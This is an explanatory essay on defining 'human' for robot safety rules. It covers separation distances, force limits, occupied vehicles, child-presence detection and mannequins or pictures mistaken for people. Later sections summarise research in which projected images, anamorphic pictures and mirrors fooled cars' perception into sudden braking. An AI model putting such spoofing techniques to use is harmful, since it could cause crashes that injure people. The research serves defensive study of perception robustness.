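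A scanner at floor level needs even more space. Leuze's *Parallel approach* adds a fixed 1,200 mm for reach, because someone whose legs are still outside the zone can lean over it. With the same speed and stopping time, the total distance is 1,680 mm before adding Z.

All of this depends on assumptions about humans, even though it needs no definition of "human", and the coverage premise holds only if those assumptions do. The ISO standard covers only the protection of people aged 14 and over, and it does not cover running, jumping or falling. A man running at 4 metres per second covers 1,200 mm in 0.3 seconds, so in the 973 mm example he would reach the robot before it stopped, even though the cameras would detect him. A small child's arm might be too thin for the system to detect in time.

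This matters for household robots because homes have many more children than factories. A footnote in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), a safety standard for personal care robots, requires anyone designing with ISO 13855 to consider whether its figures suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. ISO lists the 2014 standard as due for revision.

The personal care standard also defines a broad category, the "safety-related object", which is a human, a domestic animal or property to be protected from harm. The robot must stop if one enters its protective stop space, so confusing a toddler with a large dog would make no difference. The category is not quite an outer bound, because its definition still contains the word "human", which a designer would have to replace with something measurable. The easiest replacement is "any object". The standard also lets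 a robot respond to such objects by slowing down, changing course or limiting its force, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

Industrial robots can use similar methods. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, their main safety standard, covers robots that share a space with people without a fence. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops to keep its distance. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people but not hard enough to hurt them. The force limits come from data about human bodies, but a robot that always stays within them doesn't need to identify what it is touching. The workshop arm can't always stay within the limits because it has to clamp crates with 400 newtons of force.

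Even a rule to "stop for anything" needs exceptions. The detection zone around DGUV's robot can't reach the floor, because the system would detect the floor as an intruder and the robot would never move. But someone could crawl through a gap above the floor, so the current standard limits the gap to 200 mm for devices that only detect a whole body entering, or 300 mm in a factory if a risk assessment shows that this is enough. A person lying flat is not much thicker than these gaps.

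DGUV handles hidden people more cautiously. If a large object enters the space between the cameras and the zone, the system must treat it as an intruder because the cameras can't see what is underneath it. The same policy would protect the roofer under the tarpaulin.

### A robot that handles boxes

A robot whose job is to grip boxes can't treat every object as a human. The engineer could exempt the boxes. If Exempt(x) means "x is a crate on the workshop's list", her outer bound becomes "x is not exempt", and the coverage premise becomes:

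∀x (Human(x) → ¬Exempt(x))

No human may be exempt, so she now needs a narrow definition of "crate" instead of a broad definition of "human". This is progress, because crates are much more uniform than people and she can choose which ones to use. But if she defines a crate loosely, as something box-sized in the place where crates usually arrive, a crouching worker might count as a crate.

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, and the man, who worked for a robotics company, was there to check that it worked properly. The Yonhap news agency reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box, gripped him and crushed him against a conveyor belt. A police official told the Associated Press that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security footage showed the man approaching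 with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the machine. The police were still considering technical defects and human error at the time, so neither account has been established as the cause.

The two accounts would require different fixes. If the robot mistook the man for a box, its test for boxes was too broad. If it reacted to the box he was carrying, the test may have been correct, and a stricter definition of "box" would not have saved him. The exemption would instead need a further condition, for example that nothing except the box is within reach of the gripper.

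Factories often deal with this by keeping people and boxes apart. A fence or light curtain surrounds the robot, which stops when anything crosses the boundary. Inside the boundary, it grips whatever arrives. The pallets still have to get out, so the controls briefly suspend the light curtain while a pallet passes, which engineers call muting. They place extra sensors so that a loaded pallet triggers them in a pattern that a person walking through would not easily produce. The pattern serves as a narrow definition of "pallet", and the curtain stops the robot for everything else.

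### Rules that need a narrower definition

Asimov's robots must also obey human beings and may not let them come to harm through inaction. A definition that errs toward counting too many things as human works badly for both duties.

If a robot obeys everything that might be human, it will obey a television or a parrot. The dangerous mistake is to take orders from something that isn't human, so the part of the rule that needs a proof is that the robot obeys only humans:

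∀x (Obeys(robot, x) → Human(x))

In the rule that the robot obeys only humans, "human" is in the "then" part, whereas in the protective rule it is in the "if" part, so the definition should err in the opposite direction. The engineer needs an inner bound, I(x), that only humans meet. If the robot obeys only what meets I, then it obeys only humans. An outer bound would not guarantee this, because the television might meet it.

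If the definition is an inner bound, the robot will ignore some people, perhaps a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke. That may be tolerable when he asks for tea but not when he shouts "stop". For most robots, obeying a parrot that says "stop" does little harm, so the engineer should use a broad condition for stopping and a narrow one for starting. Factory controls already differ in this way. An emergency stop button works whether a hand or a falling box presses it. ISO 13855 defines controls that can immediately increase the risk, such as start and reset buttons, as a separate category requiring "deliberate human action".

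The choice is harder for a rule about rescue. Suppose the workshop is on fire and a robot has time to carry four things outside. Ben is asleep inside under a blanket, and twenty sacks and rolled-up coats also meet the outer bound. A rule to rescue everything that meets it would require 21 rescues, so no program could satisfy the rule, let alone be proved to. If the engineer relaxed the rule to "rescue as many as possible", the robot might take the four sacks nearest the door. If the rule used an inner bound that requires a visible face, the robot would have no duty to rescue anyone, because the blanket covers Ben's face.

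The protective rule avoids this problem because a robot can usually refrain from harming any number of things at once by standing still, whereas rescues compete for its time. The engineer could tell the robot to rescue clear humans first and then whatever else is most likely to be human, but that requires a ranking, which neither bound provides.

The car that must hit one of two obstacles also has to rank them by how likely each is to be a person. If it is skidding towards a woman in a wheelchair and a rubbish bin, both meet the outer bound, so a rule based on that bound forbids hitting either. If the inner bound requires a standing figure, neither meets it, so a rule based on it permits hitting either. Neither rule makes the car choose the bin, as any sensible driver would.

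### How likely is likely enough?

Such an estimate also helps the robot decide whether to treat a doubtful object as human. Let p be the probability that the object is human, F the loss from a false alarm, and M the loss from a missed human.

If the robot treats the object as human, it makes a mistake only if the object isn't one, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it treats the object as something else, the expected cost is pM. Treating it as human is cheaper when:

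pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the threshold is:

p = F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed human as a loss of 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a lump under a tarpaulin is a person, ignoring it has an expected loss of 20, while stopping for it has an expected loss of 0.98. The robot should stop, even though the lump is almost certainly not a person.

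The same calculation shows why obedience needs a narrow definition. Suppose that obeying a non-human is 1,000 times as bad as ignoring a human. The threshold becomes 1,000/1,001, so the robot should obey only if it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the speaker is human.

Both figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose a warehouse robot handles 5,000 objects a day, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a person. That chance is below the threshold, so the robot would treat every object as a box, including an average of two or three people a day. Nobody would accept that, which suggests that 1,000 is far too low for M. If M is a million, the threshold is about one in a million. The protective rule itself allows no trade, so a robot that uses any threshold above zero can at best be guaranteed to harm humans rarely.

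The consequences of an error also vary with the situation. Czarnecki and Salay argue that the safety requirements on a car's perception should depend on the crash risk a wrong decision would cause, so the limits on uncertainty would differ between driving situations. A false alarm does little harm if a robot arm can pause for a second. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a motorway could be hit from behind, so F may include injuries to people too.

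Frequent false alarms can also lead people to defeat the safeguard. DGUV reports that some workers optimise their routes and accept triggering the detection system if it doesn't slow them down much. It expects a badly shaped detection zone to cause more unwanted stops and give people a reason to tamper with the system. The formula treats each object separately, so it doesn't count the people the robot will miss after someone switches off the safeguard.

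A more basic difficulty is that p can't always be estimated from records. For the lump, an engineer could use records of how often people are found under tarpaulins. There is no such record for an embryo, because the disagreement about embryos isn't about how often something happens. She could still choose a number, such as the share of people who call an embryo human, but she would then be settling a moral dispute by opinion poll.

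### Letting a record settle the case

When the robot can't judge a case, the engineer can have it look up somebody else's decision. Suppose Cleared(x) means that an authorised person has recorded that x is not human. The robot then protects everything that meets the outer bound unless somebody has cleared it:

∀x ((O(x) ∧ ¬Cleared(x)) → ¬Harms(robot, x))

To derive the protective rule from here, the engineer needs both the coverage premise and the premise that nobody ever clears a human. The proof then depends partly on whoever keeps the record, who may have better evidence than the robot or may have the legal authority to decide.

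Factories already rely on such declarations. Someone who walks through a light curtain may then stand between it and the machine, where the curtain no longer detects her. So the machine stays off until a person presses a reset button, in effect declaring that nobody is inside. ISO 13855 has rules for positioning these buttons so that people inside the guarded space can't easily reach them. Maintenance workers declare that someone is inside when each puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch before climbing in. The machine can't start until every worker has removed their own lock.

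The engineer should prefer records that remove protection to records that add it, unless protecting everything by default would stop the robot from working. If a record can only remove protection, as a declaration of death might, a missing entry leaves the person protected. If a record is needed to add protection, as with a declared pregnancy or a padlock, someone who forgets or doesn't know to make the declaration gets none.

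Records can also go out of date. A worker might correctly clear an empty crate in the morning, and a child might climb into it in the afternoon. The robot would read the tag, find that the crate was cleared and clamp it with 400 newtons. An entry should therefore expire after a set time or as soon as anyone opens the crate.

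## People hidden by costumes, protective suits and vehicles

Nobody disputes that a child inside a crate, an actor in a bear costume, a firefighter in breathing gear and the passengers on a bus are human, so these cases raise no moral question for the engineer. She has to write a definition that still includes people when something covers them, and work out which harms can reach them through the covering.

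### Costumes and work clothes

Clothes have no effect on whether someone is human, so Human(x) shouldn't mention clothing, visible skin or outline. Those details belong in the requirements for the robot's sensors. Czarnecki and Salay recommend that a specification for pedestrian detection include clothing variations that could affect perception, along with lighting and how much of the person is hidden. If the engineer forgets to list a costume there, testers may overlook it, but the wearer still counts as human and missing him is still a failure. If she had put the list in the definition, someone in an unlisted costume would be as unprotected as Ben was.

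Developers have trained self-driving software on costumes since at least 2015. That October, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, employees' children came to work dressed as ghouls and superheroes, and the team asked the families to spend time around its parked cars. According to Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), this gave the software practice at recognising children of all shapes and sizes. Waymo (2019) later wrote that when its cars come across people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a street corner, the software detects that something strange is going on and the car proceeds more cautiously.

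Slowing down for anything unfamiliar works for both an occupied costume and a runaway balloon, so the car doesn't have to determine whether a dinosaur costume has a person inside. It gives a child in a costume less protection, though, because Waymo's cars can take the extra care they use around children, who may dart into the road, only if the software recognises that the person inside is a child. Neither account gives figures for how often the software misses people in costumes.

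An inflatable dinosaur costume also hides the wearer's hips, knees and elbows, which detection software seems to rely on. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), hiding lower-body joints raised pedestrian detectors' miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A typical case was someone standing behind a low, wide obstacle such as a parked car, so the figures are only indirect evidence of what a costume would do.

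Another approach is to ignore the body's shape. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that detects clothing by how it reflects different wavelengths of light, which might help to find people with unusual outlines. In crowded places it sometimes detected only the clothes on a person's upper body, or merged separate detections into one. Defining a human as something that reflects light like clothing would be no better than using a list of body parts, since the definition would include clothes on a washing line and exclude most swimmers.

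Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that even clothing common in daily life can cause trouble if the training data doesn't contain enough of it. His team found that an early perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. He also asks what a car would do about a student with a large stop sign printed on his T-shirt. If the software can give each object only one label, "stop sign" might replace "pedestrian". A robot's designers can prevent this by making the human predicate independent of every other label, so that the student still counts as human whatever else he resembles.

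In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving, industry practitioners report that they still see perception software miss pedestrians partly or entirely because of the colour of their clothes, for example when it blends into the background.

The best measurements concern road workers' clothes rather than costumes. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests of four recent cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road at walking pace. The testers dressed the dummy first in ordinary clothes and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. At night, with dipped headlights and no street lighting, the cars avoided the dummy in the following numbers of runs:

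| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The totals are almost the same, but the average doesn't show what happened with the Accord, which hit the dummy in high-visibility clothes at full speed every time, without a warning. In daylight it had avoided the dummy in all ten runs, five in each outfit.

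The Accord reacted to the dummy in three of its ten night runs, all three among the five with ordinary clothes. If clothing had no effect, the chance of this would still be 1 in 12, so the result is weak evidence by itself. But Kidd and Spivey (2024) found something similar in an earlier study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They tested three 2023 models with a mannequin in four outfits and under three levels of road lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the mannequin wore black with reflective strips in a pattern that shows the movement of a walking body, which helps human drivers recognise a pedestrian.

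This matters because about 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to AAA. The Camry and Forester results show that cars on sale can handle these clothes, at least in these tests. As with the roofer under the tarpaulin, the Accord's failure to brake is a detection problem, which a new definition of a human being would not fix.

A costume gives its wearer almost no protection. Fur and nylon pass on nearly all the force of a blow, so a robot should treat contact with the costume as contact with the wearer. A costume can also add a danger. If the tail of a dinosaur costume sticks out a metre behind the wearer, a robot that catches it can pull her over without touching her body.

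### What gets through a protective suit

Protective suits stop some harms, so the engineer has to ask whether force on the suit is force on the person. Padding does not reduce a steady force. Suppose Ana is wearing a thickly padded suit and standing with her back to the wall when the workshop arm presses on her chest with 400 newtons. The padding compresses until it pushes back on the arm with 400 newtons, and by then it is also pushing on Ana with 400 newtons.

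The suit's padding spreads the force out. If the arm's gripper has an area of 20 square centimetres, the pressure under it is 200 kilopascals. If the padding spreads the same force over 400 square centimetres, the pressure on Ana's chest falls to 10 kilopascals. Whether the suit has prevented harm may therefore depend on whether the definition of harm limits force or pressure. The workshop's definition limits force to 100 newtons, so the suit makes no difference under it.

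Padding helps more against a blow because it gives the arm a longer distance in which to stop. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second carries 20 joules of energy:

½mv² = ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 J

The average force that stops it is the energy divided by the stopping distance. Over 1 centimetre that is 2,000 newtons, and over 5 centimetres it is 400.

Some divers wear a rigid metal suit that keeps the air inside at surface pressure. At a depth of 300 metres, the sea presses on every square centimetre of the suit with about 300 newtons. If an underwater robot squeezed the suit from both sides with 400 newtons, it would add very little to that load, and the diver might not notice. But if the robot nicked a seal with a force of 5 newtons, the leak could kill the diver.

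So a limit on force would forbid the harmless squeeze and permit the fatal nick. With an exoskeleton, a frame of rigid bars that a worker straps on to help with lifting, such a limit can fail even when the only danger is force. Suppose that a robot pushes with 90 newtons on the end of a bar 50 centimetres from its hinge, and that a strap 10 centimetres from the hinge holds the wearer's forearm. If the forearm is all that stops the bar from turning, the force on it is:

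90 × 50 ÷ 10 = 450 N

The robot has stayed under its limit of 100 newtons, but it has pressed on the wearer with four and a half times that.

The engineer can still start by treating force on a suit as force on the person. This is cautious when the suit is padded or when the robot squeezes a rigid shell. She then needs further limits on leverage, on pushing the wearer over and on damaging anything that keeps out water, gas or heat. If a robot's job requires gripping a rigid suit firmly, she can allow that for a particular model of suit, up to a tested load.

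### Where the protected body ends

Definitions of a pedestrian usually specify who counts as one, but not whether what a person wears or rides in counts as part of them. Waymo's *Pedestrian Safety Month* quotes the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which defines a pedestrian as any person on foot, including someone sitting or lying down. Waymo adds users of wheelchairs and other mobility devices. Neither definition determines whether a robot may grab a person's wheelchair.

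The skin is the wrong boundary for limiting force. A rule that stopped at the skin would let a robot clamp a man's prosthetic leg with 400 newtons and drag him across the floor by it. If a surgeon has anchored the leg in the bone, the force goes straight into what remains of the man's own leg. But if he has taken the leg off and put it on a bench, it should not count as a human being, and the robot should be able to pick it up.

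The engineer can ask whether a prosthetic leg is attached to its wearer, meaning that moving it would move him or press on him, without deciding whether it is really part of him. The robot applies the same limits to the leg as to his skin until he takes it off. Smashing the detached leg would still leave him unable to walk, but whether that counts as harm to him depends on how the rule defines harm.

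This test also gives sensible answers for wheelchairs, crutches and exoskeletons. A crate in Ana's hands is harder, because a robot that helps with the lifting has to take it from her. The robot could pull gently until she let go, after which the limits would no longer apply. The test does not protect someone with a pacemaker, because the pacemaker is already inside the skin and a strong magnet can disrupt it from several centimetres away, without the robot touching anything.

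A driver in a seat belt is attached to the car in the same sense, but it would be odd to apply the limits for skin to a car's bumper. Occupants also move around inside a vehicle or get out and leave it empty.

### An undamaged car and an injured passenger

In some automated car parks, a low robot slides under each car, lifts it by the wheels and carries it to a space. Suppose the robot has a rule never to damage a vehicle, and a man is asleep on the back seat of the next car.

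The robot carries the car at 3 metres per second and then stops within a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 30 metres per second squared, or about three times the acceleration due to gravity. The car is strapped down and undamaged, but the man slides off the seat and hits the seats in front. In a second case, the robot parks the car on the roof, in the sun, with the windows closed. In a third, it parks the car on the lowest level, which floods in a storm. In all three cases the robot obeys its rule and the man can be injured or killed.

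Heat kills people in undamaged cars every year. Smart Eye's *What Euro NCAP 2026 Says About Child Presence Detection*, a blog post by a company that sells in-car monitoring systems, gives an average of 37 child heatstroke deaths a year in parked vehicles in the United States.

### How a robot can decide whether a vehicle is empty

The safest policy is to treat every vehicle as occupied. This barely changes the behavior of a robot that only has to avoid collisions, because it should avoid hitting empty cars too. Before driverless cars, the assumption was also almost always correct for moving vehicles, since somebody had to be driving.

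Cars now drive to their next passenger with nobody aboard, and some delivery vehicles have no seats. If a rule treats every vehicle as occupied, it gives a skidding car no basis for hitting an empty delivery vehicle rather than a hatchback with a family inside. The rule is a greater burden on a robot whose work would harm anyone inside a vehicle. A scrapyard robot could never crush a car, and the parking robot would have to keep every car on the roof cool all summer.

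When NHTSA adapted US crash standards to automated vehicles in 2022, it exempted vehicles designed to carry only goods from many of the requirements that protect occupants. This is reasonable because goods don't need seat belts or airbags, but the design then depends on nobody ever being inside. A stowaway would have no seat, belt or airbag, and might die in a collision that a car passenger would survive.

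A second policy is to rely on a record that the vehicle is empty. A robotaxi company knows when a ride ended and which doors have opened since. At a scrapyard, a worker can look inside each car and attach a tag. Records are easy to keep and let the crusher operate, but they can go out of date, like the tag on the workshop crate.

To protect children, many cars record that a rear door opened before a journey and remind the driver at the end to check the back seat. Engineers call this indirect sensing, because the car infers that there may be a child without detecting one. A three-year-old who climbs into a parked car may never trigger the reminder, since there is no journey.

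The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, no longer rewards indirect child-detection systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*, a summary of a United Nations working document, covers 113 vehicles that Euro NCAP rated under its 2025 rules. The share with indirect systems fell from 46 per cent in 2024 to 27 per cent, while the share that sense a child directly rose from 12 to 31 per cent. Most of the cars had no direct system, so a robot could not yet rely on querying every car to find out whether a child is inside.

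### A working test for "a human is inside"

The third policy is to sense the occupants, which Euro NCAP defines precisely enough for laboratories to test. The edition in force is version 1.2 of its *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol*, dated July 2026 and part of the rules that took effect that January. It defines direct sensing as detecting a human inside the vehicle by tracking "heartbeat, respiration, movement, or any other sign of life".

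To earn points for child presence detection, a car must detect children up to and including the age of six. The protocol covers children left behind in a car, and children aged three to six who get into an unlocked car and can't get out. For children left behind, the system must allow for every likely position in the cabin. For those who climbed in, it must also cover the driver's seat and the footwells, where a child might hide. The protocol excludes the luggage area in both cases.

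If the driver locks the car with a child inside, the car must give a first warning within 15 seconds. If the child is still there, the car must give louder or more persistent warnings for at least 20 minutes. For the highest score, it must also do something about the heat within ten minutes of locking. It can run the air conditioning, unlock the doors or contact someone who can rescue the child.

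Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) includes a test with a sleeping newborn, normally the hardest subject to detect. The newborn lies in a rear-facing seat under a blanket with the sunshade up, and only its chest moves. The protocol sets a sleeping child's breathing rate at 30 breaths per minute for a newborn, 22 at one year old, 20 at three and 18 at six. If a system reacts to occupants of any age and the manufacturer shows that a newborn is the hardest to detect, the manufacturer needs to supply data only for the newborn. The newborn serves as an outer bound because a system that detects the faintest breathing should also detect stronger breathing.

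Laboratories test in-car child detection with a breathing dummy instead of a newborn. 4activeSystems' *All CPD Dummies Now Officially Euro NCAP Certified* (2026) reports that the company's range now extends to six-year-olds. The dummies reproduce the breathing and small movements of a child in deep sleep, in light sleep, waking up or fully awake, and their material has the same radar properties as human tissue. Strictly speaking, every successful test with a dummy is a false alarm, because there is no human in the car. A carmaker could also tune a sensor to the dummy and miss real babies, whose breathing varies more. Euro NCAP therefore requires carmakers to check their systems with real people as well.

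The tests don't penalise a system for reacting to a dog. This makes sense, because responding to the alarm takes the owner only a few minutes and the dog may need rescuing too. Euro NCAP mentions pets only because some cars have a mode that keeps the cabin comfortable for an animal, and the laboratory checks that this mode doesn't accidentally switch off child detection.

False alarms could still do harm, because the driver may turn the system off. Euro NCAP allows this for a single journey or for up to 30 days, with a warning light to show that it has been turned off. If a dog owner turned it off for 30 days, it would not protect a neighbour's child who climbed into the car in the third week.

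For the protective rule, the gaps in the test matter more than the dogs do. A car can pass if it ignores adults, so the man asleep on the back seat might not set off the alarm. Neither might a seven-year-old, or anyone in the boot. To treat a car as empty because its sensor is silent, the engineer would need this premise, where v is a vehicle:

∀x ∀v ((Human(x) ∧ In(x, v)) → Alarm(v))

The assumption is that a vehicle's alarm goes off whenever a human is inside. Euro NCAP's tests support this only for young children in the cabin. An alarm is therefore a good reason for a robot to protect a car, but the absence of one doesn't justify crushing it, because someone could still be inside.

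Euro NCAP also awards points if a car includes the number of people aboard in eCall, the message that European cars send to emergency services after a serious crash. If the message reports three occupants, rescuers know that they must find at least three people. But the count might miss a baby on someone's lap, and a rescue robot that stopped searching after finding three people could then leave the baby behind.

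The policy should depend on what the robot is about to do. A robot that only drives around cars can treat them all as occupied. A parking robot can do the same when it brakes, and use a sensor as a further safeguard against someone overheating inside. Before a scrapyard robot crushes a car, a person should check inside it, including the boot, and the yard should then keep it locked until the crusher starts.

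### The container rule

Crates, suits and vehicles all need the same kind of rule. The robot must protect the container whenever it may hold a human, and a separate rule must cover the harms that pass through it. Let MayHold(c) mean that nobody has ruled out a human inside the container c. Let Breaks(robot, c) mean that the robot crushes, pierces or opens it dangerously, and let Exposes(robot, c) mean that the robot subjects it to something that gets through an intact shell, such as heat or a sudden stop. The two rules are:

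- Shell: ∀c (MayHold(c) → ¬Breaks(robot, c))
- Contents: ∀c (MayHold(c) → ¬Exposes(robot, c))

To prove that people inside are safe, the engineer also needs two premises (∨ means "or"):

- Coverage: ∀x ∀c ((Human(x) ∧ In(x, c)) → MayHold(c))
- Routes: ∀x ∀c ((Human(x) ∧ In(x, c) ∧ Harms(robot, x)) → (Breaks(robot, c) ∨ Exposes(robot, c)))

Suppose the parking robot harms the sleeping man. By the routes premise, it must have broken the car or exposed it to something harmful. By the coverage premise, the car counts as one that may hold a human, so the two rules forbid both. The robot therefore can't have harmed him.

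The proof works even if the robot doesn't see the man or recognise him as human, but somebody must have thought of every way of harming him. A list of heat, sudden stops and water leaves out exhaust fumes and electric shock. The engineer could avoid the list by defining Exposes(robot, c) as "does anything to c that would harm a human inside it", but she would then have to decide which human to imagine. Since the robot doesn't know who is inside, she should imagine the most easily hurt person who could be there. For a car, that would probably be a newborn lying loose on the seat.

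If the parking robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared to protect the newborn, it needs 4.5 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, whereas the violent stop took 15 centimetres. It would also have to slow down early for every space, even though most of the cars would be empty.

The routes premise fails if the robot is in the container too. A cleaning robot on a bus can run over a passenger's foot without doing anything to the bus, so inside the bus the ordinary protective rule has to apply to each person. Containers can also be inside other containers, as when a driver stays in her car on a ferry. A robot loading the ferry must then treat the ship as occupied even if every seat in the passenger lounge is empty. (The womb is a container in this sense too, whatever the engineer decides about the unborn child.)

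After a crash, firefighters often have to cut the roof off a car to get the driver out. The shell rule would stop a robot from helping them, even if the driver was bleeding, because the robot would be breaking a container that certainly holds a human. The engineer could let a rescuer suspend the shell rule for that car but keep the limits on what the cutter may do to the driver.

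## Mannequins, statues and pictures of people

A shop mannequin has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so it meets most definitions of "human" that rely on appearance. Under the protective rule, mistakenly counting mannequins as human puts nobody at risk, because the engineer's robot still protects every person and also can't crush a mannequin. For this rule, labelling a mannequin as an adult pedestrian, as the nuScenes annotators do, is safer than leaving it unlabelled, as Waymo's do.

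A car should brake for a bronze statue in the road whether or not its software classifies it as a person, because hitting it at 50 km/h could kill the people in the car. Braking for a picture has no such benefit, since there is nothing to hit. Counting statues and pictures as human also causes problems when a robot has to do more than leave them alone.

### False alarms that hurt people

A car needs to recognise pedestrians partly because their movements are hard to predict, so it has to plan more cautiously around them. But a car that brakes hard for a picture of a person risks being hit from behind, just as it does when it brakes for a plastic bag. Salay and Czarnecki describe a design that limits these false alarms. If the trained software reports a pedestrian but with low confidence, the car falls back on a simple rule that treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. They concede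 that applying this rule to every object would be unrealistic. The rule would reject a giant figure on a billboard but accept a life-size one on the side of a bus.

False alarms can also cost lives in a rescue, as with the sacks in the burning workshop. If a robot picks four figures at random from a clothes shop with 30 mannequins and one unconscious assistant, its chance of saving her is 4 in 31, or about 13 per cent. (Contests for rescue robots don't discourage this mistake, since the casualties there are manikins.)

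Even a robot that only has to stop for people can fail because of a picture. For example, a robot that carries medicine around a hospital and waits whenever somebody is in its way may stop in front of a hand-washing poster with a life-size nurse on it and wait for her to move. Anyone with a large printer could stop such a robot on purpose. Staff might respond to these false stops by switching off the robot's detection of people, and it would then no longer stop for real people.

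### A face on the side of a bus

In November 2018 a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly recorded Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, crossing against a red light. Tang (2018) reported in *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking* that the camera had picked up an advertisement with her face on the side of a bus.

The system displayed her photograph at the junction on a public screen that the city used to shame jaywalkers. According to Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018), the screen also showed her government ID number and name, with the wrong surname. The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system to reduce false recognitions. Engadget thought it unclear what they could have changed.

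The system wrongly treated a picture as a pedestrian and the woman in it as present. Unlike a mannequin, which usually resembles nobody in particular, a photograph can identify a real person, so a false alarm can harm someone miles away.

A robot at the same junction could have protected the face on the bus at no cost to Dong. The camera was following a different kind of rule, under which it should report only humans who cross on red:

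∀x (Reports(camera, x) → (Human(x) ∧ CrossesOnRed(x)))

"Human" is in the "then" part of this rule, as it is in the rule that a robot obeys only humans, so the engineer needs an inner bound that no picture can meet. The face on the bus may well have crossed on red, but it was a picture and should fail that bound.

### Projected pedestrians

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether flat images, which they called phantoms, could fool two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630. Some phantoms appeared for only a few milliseconds. Mirsky's web page at Ben-Gurion University summarises the results. Tesla's Autopilot braked when the team projected a pedestrian onto the road. It also stopped the car suddenly in the middle of a road because of a road sign hidden in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye device gave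 false notifications about projected signs.

A rule about obstacles would handle an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road better than a rule about pedestrians would, as long as the car detects obstacles with lidar or radar. The image has no height, so neither sensor should detect an obstacle there.

The team's remedy was software that checks an object's surroundings, its surface and the light it reflects. Security Affairs reproduces their result, an AUC of 0.99. This means that if the software scores one real object and one phantom, both picked at random, it ranks them correctly 99 per cent of the time. A carmaker can't tell from this figure how many real pedestrians the software would discard at any given setting. That number matters most for the protective rule, because discarding a pedestrian could kill them, while the only benefit of discarding a phantom is avoiding some braking.

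Later experiments suggest that the weakness remains. A separate study, *PHANTOM* (2025), used anamorphic pictures, which are drawn in distorted perspective so that they look solid from one direction. Camera software mistook these flat pictures for real vehicles, apparently because it relied on details such as wheels and rear edges. The study also describes how a false detection could make one car brake hard and send emergency messages to nearby vehicles, which would then brake or change route.

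Lidar does not fully solve the problem either. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to make a self-driving car's lidar report obstacles that weren't there. In one arrangement, the false obstacle appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car braked so hard that a following vehicle would probably have hit it.

Neither experiment shows whether a car on sale in 2026 would brake for a projected person, since one used pictures of vehicles and the other used mirrors. Better cameras alone may not help. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of tricks that fool face recognition, takes the 2020 results as a warning that sharper but undefended sensors are more vulnerable to high-quality fakes. Comparing a camera with a lidar would be safer, because a picture that fools one will not necessarily fool the other, but the car must still not ignore a pedestrian whom only one of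 them detects.

### Five tests for telling a likeness from a person

A robot could test whether a figure has depth, gives off heat, moves, breathes or is somewhere people normally go. Each test misclassifies some humans and some objects.

| Test | A human who fails it | An object that passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | someone lying in a shallow ditch, level with the ground | a statue |
| Heat | someone in front of a wall as warm as her skin | a heated dummy |
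| Movement | a guard standing to attention | a dummy with walking legs |
| Breathing | someone holding her breath | a breathing child dummy |
| Place | an actor posing in a shop window | a picture on a bus at a crossing |

Unlike the others, depth could go into the definition itself. Leaving embryos aside, every human is more than a centimetre thick, so the engineer can safely exempt anything she knows is thinner. Looking flat to the sensors isn't a good enough reason to exempt an object, because the robot's sensors fail to measure the depth of the person in the ditch from where it is standing. The exemption must also apply only to the picture. There were presumably passengers behind the advertisement in Ningbo, so a robot that dismissed the face would still have had to protect the bus.

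Heat, movement, breathing and location can't be part of the definition of a human being, because people remain human when they are cold, still, holding their breath or in a shop window. These traits can only be evidence that something is human, and manufacturers have built objects that show the same traits. 4activeSystems' *4activePA-adult* describes a heated dummy for night tests with infrared cameras. The breathing dummies that laboratories leave in parked cars would pass a test for breathing.

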